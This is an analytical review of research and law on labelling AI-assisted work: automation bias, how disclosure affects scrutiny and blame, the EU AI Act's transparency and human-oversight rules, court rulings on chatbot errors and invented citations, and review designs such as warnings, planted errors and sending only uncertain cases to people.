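People given one option also felt they had less influence on the crash and understood the situation less well. Their lower sense of responsibility therefore looks like a fair judgment of how little control they had. They could have rejected the AI's only suggestion, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a "pseudo-choice", because rejecting the suggestion would not have got the drone out of trouble.

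The developer's responsibility ratings were similar in every group, even where the reviewer's were lower. It is less clear whether the AI's ratings changed. The paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

In the lending experiments, participants who imagined themselves as the reviewer took 7 to 10 points more responsibility for a mistake when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. This is some evidence against the idea that people use AI as an excuse, but accepting blame in an imagined scenario has no consequences. In a real bank, where a job might be at stake, people might be much keener to blame the software.

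The two sets of results are consistent if people feel responsible in proportion to the control they think they have. In the lending story, the employee seemed freer than the AI. In the drone task, the AI had already decided for the group given only one option. An AI label on a report removes none of the reviewer's options, so neither study gives reason to expect the label alone to weaken the reviewer's sense of responsibility. A screen that offers only an "approve" button might well weaken it, whether or not the screen mentions AI.

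No experiment seems to have measured both scrutiny and blame while randomly assigning an AI label. Faas and colleagues recorded decision times, accuracy and felt responsibility, but they varied the number of options rather than the label. People with one option decided faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising when the AI had removed the wrong answers. The Greek grading experiment randomised the label and measured how responsible the grader seemed, but it did not report how long teachers spent checking.

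It is still unclear whether reviewers who feel more responsible for AI-assisted work actually check it more. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same documents with and without a label, planting errors in some of them and recording which sources the reviewers opened. They could then reveal an error that got through and ask both the reviewers and outside observers to rate separately how much they blame the reviewer, the author, the AI and the organisation. Separate ratings would show whether blame had shifted between them or increased overall.

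### Whether a warning makes the author less careful

The best-known evidence that disclosure can make people behave worse comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). The experiment, which Cain describes in full in a dissertation of the same name, involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

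The researchers paid some advisers for how accurate the estimator's guess was and others for how high it was, which gave the latter a reason to exaggerate. Some estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest saw a note about it in large bold type below the advice, while others didn't know.

| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
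|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers' advice exceeded their own private estimates by about $3.30 when their conflict of interest was undisclosed and by about $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off, with significantly larger errors.

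The students tended to undervalue the jars, which complicates the result. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off. Some exaggerated advice was also closer to the truth than honest advice would have been. Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoids this problem, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who were paid for high guesses suggested an average of about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average.

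Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it. The second is moral licensing. People usually avoid misleading others because they would feel guilty, but disclosure may ease this guilt by letting them think the other person has had fair warning. Both would lead to higher suggestions in the coin experiment. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports new experiments on the two mechanisms.

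Psychologists also use "moral licensing" more broadly, to mean that a good first act leads to worse behaviour afterwards than a neutral act would (definition quoted in Donnelly, 2024). The evidence for this broader effect is shaky. Published studies tend to report larger effects than unpublished ones, and three attempts to repeat a well-known experiment, in which people wrote about their own good qualities, all failed. These problems make moral licensing a less secure explanation for what the advisers studied by Cain and colleagues did. They don't directly refute Cain and colleagues, because the advisers may have felt excused by the warning rather than proud of their honesty.

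Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found less bias when estimators got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less bias when people could punish bad advice, and Sah found less bias when advisers followed a medical norm of putting patients first.

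Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback could expose advice outside it as a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, anyone who chose to punish bad advice could be certain the penalty would reach a guilty adviser. Real advisers can usually claim that they meant well, and often they did. The reply is reasonable, although Cain is defending his own work. Deck and Tracy's coin-jar experiment, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, supports a middle position. It found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

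The comparison with AI disclosure is weakest where it depends on a conflict of interest. Cain's advisers earned more by misleading people, but someone who drafts a report with a chatbot usually wants the report to be right. In the house experiment, disclosure barely changed what advisers paid for accuracy suggested, from about $204,000 without it to $205,000 with it. Strategic exaggeration also has no obvious counterpart in AI-assisted work. An author who expects readers to distrust such work might oversell it, but might also check it more carefully to gain their trust.

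Moral licensing applies better to AI-assisted work, because people who use AI save time if they skip the checking. Someone might send a report without opening its sources, reasoning that the label makes checking the reader's job. If the reader assumes the sender has already checked, the sources go unchecked. The coin-jar and house-price experiments didn't test this, because their advisers could give bad advice but had no work to skip. A direct test would ask people to prepare a report from an AI draft containing errors, tell only some of them that the report will carry an AI label, and compare how many errors each group leaves in.

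Cain and Banker's reply also suggests that such carelessness is most likely with errors that are easy to excuse as honest mistakes, such as a weak argument or a slightly wrong forecast. An invented reference is easy to expose, so an author who discloses AI use and expects readers to look up the references has good reason to check them first.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a 2026 survey, offers a few hints about blame at work. One respondent complained of receiving "Broken links, unvetted assumptions, and more" from colleagues. These colleagues had neither checked the AI's output nor said how much they had checked, so disclosure can't have made them careless. Seventeen respondents (1.7%) were happy to receive rough AI output as long as the sender made clear that it was a draft and what it was for, in which case both people know who still has to check it.

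### What it costs to admit using AI

Disclosure can only affect scrutiny or blame if people disclose, and they have reasons not to. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Disclosure reduced students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%. Trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

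Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more. Whether this encourages honesty depends on how likely exposure is. For someone who cares only about keeping others' trust, disclosing makes sense if:

chance of exposure > loss of trust from disclosing / loss of trust from exposure

Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 30% (an invented figure) by being exposed. The designer would keep more trust on average by not disclosing, unless the chance of exposure was greater than two in three. Most people also care about being honest, so more will disclose than this calculation implies. But most of the harm from a disclosure rule that nobody enforces will fall on the people who obey it.

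In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann similarly warn that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use may encourage people to conceal it and penalise those who follow the rules, even if their work is just as good. They trace the loss to a sense that using AI is not the normal way to work, shows less commitment and is less authentic. These are judgments about the person, so lower trust doesn't show that anyone checked the work more closely.

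The penalty could, however, counteract moral licensing. An author who knows that disclosing AI use will make readers doubt their competence has more reason to make sure the work is right. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the author expects readers to find the errors.

Interviews and surveys suggest that people expect the penalty. "I would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools," said one respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026). Others said that whether they disclosed AI use depended on the audience and the stakes, and in some situations people told colleagues but not clients. Clients may therefore get the least warning, although they are often less able than colleagues to spot a mistake. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which reviews research on the subject, describes shame and unease even among authors who disclosed honestly.

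In the experiment reported in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, people thought disclosure was more necessary when AI had done more of the writing, but how much effort the writer had put in made no notable difference. This gives little support to people who might feel they have less to disclose because they have checked their work thoroughly.

In the workplace survey, 118 respondents (11.9%) said that disclosure should state how much AI had contributed, not just that it was used. Knowing this helped them decide how closely to check the work. But disclosure can seem pointless when employers tell staff to use AI. One respondent thought that crediting AI was good practice but said that everyone put their work through it, "because they tell me to".

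In an article on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations could either require disclosure and enforce it with tools such as AI detectors, or build a culture in which AI use is normal and accepted. The code review experiment, in a workplace where AI use was already routine, suggests that the second approach might remove the penalty.

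## What the law asks of labels and of human reviewers

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, a publisher can leave the AI label off certain texts if a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. But Article 14, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, is based on the concern that reviewers may follow the machine too readily. Publishers have had to comply with Article 50 since August 2026, while lawmakers have postponed Article 14 until at least December 2027.

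### Article 50 and the editorial exemption

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate content must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated or AI-altered text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

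The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret the rule on text narrowly. The rule would cover an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council, a listed company's report to investors or a storm warning on social media, but not novels, internal company documents or a consultant's advice to a client. On that reading, it would normally also exclude a suggested grade or a colleague's diagnosis, so it would be of little help to most of the professional reviewers in the experiments.

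The Commission says the purpose of Article 50 is to reduce deception and help people make informed decisions. This aim is more modest than making people check content more carefully, an effect that the experiments on public labels give little reason to expect.

A publisher can omit the label from a text if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes.

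The exemption is sensible if editors actually check the content. Readers learn from a label that a machine was involved, but any checking is left to them. Under the exemption, the publisher does the checking and readers know whom to hold responsible. One editor who looks up the facts in an article could easily prevent more harm than a label seen by 10,000 readers, few of whom will look up anything.

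The exemption would also make labels more informative if every publisher used it whenever possible. A label would then mean that nobody had properly reviewed the text, which is a better reason for doubt than the use of AI alone. But readers can't draw that conclusion, because publishers are free to label reviewed text as well. The EU's optional icons show the letters "AI", with or without the word "generated" or "modified", and don't show whether anyone reviewed the text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists noticeability, understanding, trust and perceived authenticity as outcomes covered by user tests of the icons, but it doesn't list checking.

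### What counts as review, and who would know

The European Commission's standard for review requires people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is having an editorial policy, running the text past another AI or approving it after a quick glance. If an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. Article 50 itself contains none of this detail, so the EU's Court of Justice could settle on a looser standard.

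It is much less clear how anyone would show that a review took place. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, originally addressed this through record-keeping. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft, from December 2025, called for publishers using the exemption to keep logs of the reviewer's identity and the date of approval. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* adds that the records had to describe the review and identify the final approved version. Publishers without these records would have had to label the text.

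The final code, published on 10 June 2026, dropped this requirement. Signatories outside the established media must have a review policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures devoted to review. They don't have to document the review of any individual text. Media companies that follow professional editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

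If an editor approves 120 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day, each gets four minutes on average, which is rarely enough to check the facts. An investigator could see this immediately from a log of approvals. Without a log, the investigator would have to reconstruct what happened from emails, editing histories and interviews with staff, and the review policy might look adequate.

Compulsory logs would burden small publishers, and an editor could enter a name and a date without having read the article. But logs would at least reveal implausibly fast approvals and tie each decision to a particular person, neither of which the final code ensures for individual texts.

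National authorities will do most of the enforcement, either on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make. But a reader who sees no label has little basis for a complaint, because the text could be human work, reviewed AI work or unreviewed AI work that breaks the law. The marks that providers must add might reveal that AI was used, if they survive copying and editing, but they can't show whether anyone reviewed the text.

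About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* web page. The authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Non-signatories must show that their own methods are adequate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A website with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

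Publishers have good reason to want the exemption, since several experiments found that labels make even accurate articles less believable. If this leads them to hire editors who check facts, the rule will improve what people read even though the articles carry no label. But a nominal review costs far less than a real one, and outsiders can't see the difference. I expect the outcome to depend more on inspections than on the wording of the exemption.

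### Article 14 and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of some products. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider might think a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. Experiments support their concern. Reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students, though training helped a little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of medical students in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not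 change how they used its diagnostic advice.

Their second objection is that the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews, how tired they are likely to be and whether anyone holds them accountable. A school could buy a grading system with an excellent warning and then give each teacher 200 scripts to approve in an afternoon. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it should be read as covering the causes that deployers control, which is plausible, though the text doesn't say so explicitly.

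Violations would also be hard to prove. One wrongly approved decision could be an ordinary mistake, so it doesn't show that the reviewer was biased towards the machine. An expert could look for a pattern, such as approvals that came too quickly, but only if the deployer had kept records. People also sometimes disagree about whether the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails a common fairness test that requires at least 80%. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably consider the result fair.

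Because the Act singles out automation bias, a provider might protect itself by designing a system that encourages reviewers to reject its advice. Reviewers would then reject more advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would lose the benefit of the good advice that reviewers rejected. That loss can be large. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues already lost far more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

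Article 14 also doesn't apply to every system that influences a reviewer. A provider can decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk if, for example, it only checks completed human assessments and isn't meant to change them without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can still make such a system influential. No authority has to approve the provider's decision before the system goes on sale.

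The human reviewer's contribution matters more under EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice treated a score as such a decision if the lender's final choice depended decisively on it. The score may still count as one even if a bank employee has full authority to overrule it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

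### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI; labelling deepfakes and public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Adding machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
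| Human oversight in listed areas such as education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

All of Article 50 therefore applies now, but Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. Even after the new dates take effect, high-risk systems of a type already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the oversight requirements for some products where other EU safety law protects people equally well, which could affect medical AI.

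The duty to educate staff about AI has also become weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff. They must now take measures to help staff develop it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A chatbot's promise and invented citations

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for AI's mistakes without waiting for these rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

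The customer could have found the mistake by reading the policy, but the tribunal did not expect him to check one part of the website against another. This makes it harder for a firm to argue that checking was the customer's job. However, the case came before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the outcome did not depend on a warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A prominent warning beside the answer might have made relying on it less reasonable. A notice that only identifies the adviser as an AI, which is what Article 50 requires, would be a weaker defence.

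Lawyers have had even less success in blaming the tool. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations after the other side couldn't find the cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also indicated that he would have viewed the matter differently if they had admitted the problem promptly.

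Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have similarly treated invented citations as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. They infer that responsibility depends on how people verify AI-assisted work, not just on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong. This seems right for lawyers, since the cases cited in *Mata* would still have been invented if the filing had carried a note saying "drafted with AI". The inference is weaker for companies, because *Moffatt* is the only company case they discuss.

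### Court rules on disclosure and certification

Some judges responded to *Mata* and similar cases with rules of two main kinds. Disclosure rules require lawyers to say that they used AI, and certification rules require them to state that a person has checked the result. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human would check anything it had drafted against conventional legal sources. Canada's Federal Court chose disclosure and asks for a declaration in documents that contain AI-generated content.

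If a disclosure rule works, it does so by prompting the judge or the opposing lawyer to look harder. A certification rule targets the author, who can find an invented case with the least effort, before anyone else has spent time on it. It also helps lawyers who don't know that chatbots invent cases, because the form lists what to check. But a careless lawyer can sign a certificate without checking the brief. American lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, which is one argument against requiring another statement. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certification rule in 2023 and decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

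We can't easily tell whether these rules have reduced invented citations by counting the cases that come to light. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings a year and finds invented citations in 20 of them. It adopts a rule, and the next year it finds them in 40. If the share of filings written with AI rose from 10% to 40% over the same period, the rate among those filings fell from 2% to 1%, even though the count doubled. That fall might be due to better chatbots or to news of other lawyers' fines rather than to the rule. Judges and opponents may also have become better at spotting invented cases, which would push the count up.

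Researchers could test this in American federal courts, where individual judges can set their own requirements and many courts assign cases to judges at random. They could run every citation in a sample of filings through a legal database, then compare judges who require certification with colleagues in the same court who don't. Because every citation would be checked, differences in how hard people look for errors wouldn't affect the comparison. The sample would have to be very large because invented citations are rare. Lawyers who appear before both kinds of judge might also become more careful everywhere, which would shrink the measured difference.

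### Responsibility with and without disclosure

Disclosing the use of AI rarely relieves anyone of responsibility for the result. A lawyer who declares AI use is still responsible for every citation. Publishers who sign the EU's code of practice acknowledge that labelling does not exempt them from other laws, so a labelled article can still be defamatory. Like the mock jurors, courts have looked for a person or organisation to hold responsible, whatever the software contributed.

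Failing to disclose AI use can be punished separately from any error in the work. A lawyer who files a false citation and also breaks a court's disclosure rule may face a penalty for each, and a European publisher can be fined for omitting a required label even if the article is accurate. Where no rule requires disclosure, whoever signed or published the work is usually responsible for it, whether or not they disclose that they used AI.

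The editorial exemption is unusual because the law requires more accountability when the label is missing. To omit the label, a publisher must have someone who reviewed the text and someone who holds editorial responsibility, with contact details that the public can find. Article 50 requires neither if the publisher adds the label, so it can publish any number of unreviewed AI articles and leave the checking to readers, provided that each article carries the icon and breaks no other law.

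## Review designs that do more than label

Readers who see a label still have to work out what to check and how. Researchers have tested designs that give reviewers more information, or that change when or whether they see the AI's work. Several of these improved checking, although most take more work than adding a label, and some helped with one kind of task but not another.

### General warnings

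The simplest step beyond a label is a warning that the AI may be wrong, such as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Some students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback and others didn't, but this made no difference to how they used the advice. The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no error to find. The trial therefore suggests that the warning didn't make ChatGPT less persuasive, but it can't show whether the warning helps people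 catch mistakes.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo and colleagues tested three aids meant to improve how people rely on advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, or made numerical estimates. The researchers measured over-reliance (following bad advice) and under-reliance (ignoring good advice) separately. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced both, and it was the only aid that significantly improved reliance overall. None of the aids did so on the estimates.

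*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants used pictures of tissue with dark and light cells to decide whether each patient had an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always the ones with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

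Some participants read a warning before starting. In the first experiment, it gave the AI's error rate or accuracy. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Warning | With the AI, not warned | With the AI, warned | AI off, not warned | AI off, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
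| "20% wrong" (experiment 1) | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| "80% correct" (experiment 1) | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| General (experiment 2) | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| General (experiment 3) | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The general warning worked well in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. The two results are compatible, given that about 200 people had AI help in the second experiment and about 165 in the third. Combining them suggests that the warning prevented mistakes on about nine in every 100 of these samples, with a margin of error of seven. Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their evidence for this is thin, because the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

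The warning seems to have done little harm where the AI was right. In the third experiment, the AI correctly classified the samples with the opposite 40/60 mix. People misclassified 13% of these samples without the AI's help, 3% with its help but no warning, and 5% with both its help and the warning.

The warning probably had more effect here than in the medical students' trial because checking was so easy. Anyone who looked at the picture could usually see which colour was more common, so the warning only had to make people look. People who worked without the AI made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Similar reminders failed with Skitka's students, perhaps because the students were busy keeping a joystick on target.

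Knowing that an AI makes mistakes isn't enough by itself to keep people from following its bad advice. In the first experiment, people who had read no warning later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either warned group's estimate, yet they had followed its bad advice the most.

### Telling reviewers where to look

A description of where a system tends to fail can help a reviewer decide which items to check. A general warning can't, because it applies equally to every item. Someone who knows that a tool summarises documents well but often gets dates wrong can check the dates and read the rest normally. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. However, someone has to test the system, describe its weaknesses and repeat the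 work when the model changes.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to recognise the kinds of cases in which a first model made mistakes. The first model predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000. They then asked 272 participants to make the same predictions. Some worked without the first model, some saw only its prediction, and others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy for similar people.

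Participants did better with any of this extra information than with the prediction alone. The AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people both helped them tell when to trust it, and accuracy helped slightly more. The information in this test was often misleading. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task, and the researchers chose the cases so that the information signalled doubt about only four of those eight. A reviewer who checked only the doubtful cases would have missed the other four errors. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which few real reviewers do.

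Source citations make claims quicker to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Some programmers used the prompt inside a code label much as readers use a citation, by comparing it with the code. Citations still take time to check, and they help only if the source exists and someone opens it.

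Another design highlights the passages where a model's uncertainty is high, to direct attention to likely errors. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, highlighting made people rely more on their own judgment whether the advice was good or bad, although the increase was not statistically significant when the advice was good. In the estimation task, it made people significantly less willing to adopt good advice in full. This looks more like a general reluctance to accept advice than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. Highlighting may work better when a reader can look up the highlighted words, such as a name or a date, than when the uncertainty concerns a whole chain of reasoning.

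### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. One remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues studied this kind of measure, which they called a cognitive forcing function, in decisions about nutrition where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Researchers often cite their 2021 paper as evidence that such measures can reduce over-reliance. The remedy also fits the finding that primary care physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its diagnosis before forming their own.

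People who form their own answer before seeing an AI's may not defend it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made an initial judgment, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

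Participants whose AI gave only a recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time in the second half. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed slightly more often, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to neglect what they alone knew. Part of the difference may instead arise because the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, leaving less room for the extra rating to improve it. Because everyone made their own judgement first, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer straight away.

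The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. If a teacher needs four minutes to mark a script and one minute to look over an AI's mark, requiring an independent mark first raises the time per script from one minute to five. The AI then provides a second opinion but no longer saves any work. An organisation could limit the extra time by requiring independent judgments only for a random sample or for the decisions that matter most.

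### Planted errors

An employer can also mix items with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Reviewers who know that some items are tests, but not which ones, have a reason to check them all.

Employers can also use planted errors to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which they can't learn from approval records. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 items a day, ten of them with planted errors, and catches seven of the ten. The margin of error on that 70% is about 28 percentage points, too wide to justify praise or blame. After ten working days at the same rate, the margin falls to about nine points. The employer also has to count how often the reviewer flags sound items.

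In this example, the tests take up 5% of the reviewer's time, and somebody has to write them and make sure none reaches a customer. Making the tests realistic is harder. If the planted errors are cruder than the AI's real ones, reviewers will learn to spot the tests and their scores will be too high. The Greek teachers' results also suggest planting errors in both directions.

Some of the label experiments used planted errors to measure how well people checked. They don't show whether regularly testing reviewers this way makes them more careful, or how long any effect lasts.

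### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Under all these measures, a person reviews every item. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked which items a person should review at all. In their first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

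People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. Part of that difference is probably because statements that are easy for an AI tend to be easier for people too. The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect of the AI's probabilities, because it compared people who saw them with people who didn't. Seeing them reduced the average time by seven seconds when the probability was above 75%, by four seconds when it was below 25%, and by about one second in between.

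The lost effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the quality of people's own information fell noticeably only for statements that the AI rated as probably false. For those, judgments based on that information alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. A more serious problem was that people were too confident in what they found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. According to the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in earlier research, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight.

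To decide which cases to automate, the researchers compared two numbers. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, simply following the AI gives the right answer with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x gets it right. The rule is:

automate if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise ask a person

When the AI gave a probability of 81%, following it would be right 81% of the time, and people who saw that figure were right about 79% of the time. At 57%, following the AI would be right 57% of the time, and people were right 64% of the time. People did better than they would have by following the AI only when its probability was between about 33% and 69%.

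In the second experiment, about 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The table adds full automation for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person, shown one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
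| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise person without the AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise person shown its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best arrangement had the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. It was more accurate than having people review everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. Almost all the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case, since showing people the probability in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

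Where a person must make every decision, the result for the three rough probabilities is more useful. A three-level marker (probably false, uncertain or probably true) should work about as well as an exact probability. It works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and someone has to keep checking that it is.

Participants saw the right answer after every statement, the kind of feedback that planted errors would allow. They became faster with practice but hardly more accurate. This is weak evidence that feedback alone does little to improve accuracy, at least over 30 or 40 items.

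When the AI decides the cases it is confident about, nobody checks its errors, and the averages don't show this. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the AI was wrong about one in six of the statements it decided. In lending or medicine, those might be the errors that human review is meant to catch, and a law that requires a person to oversee each decision could prohibit this arrangement. The experiment also treated both kinds of error as equally bad.

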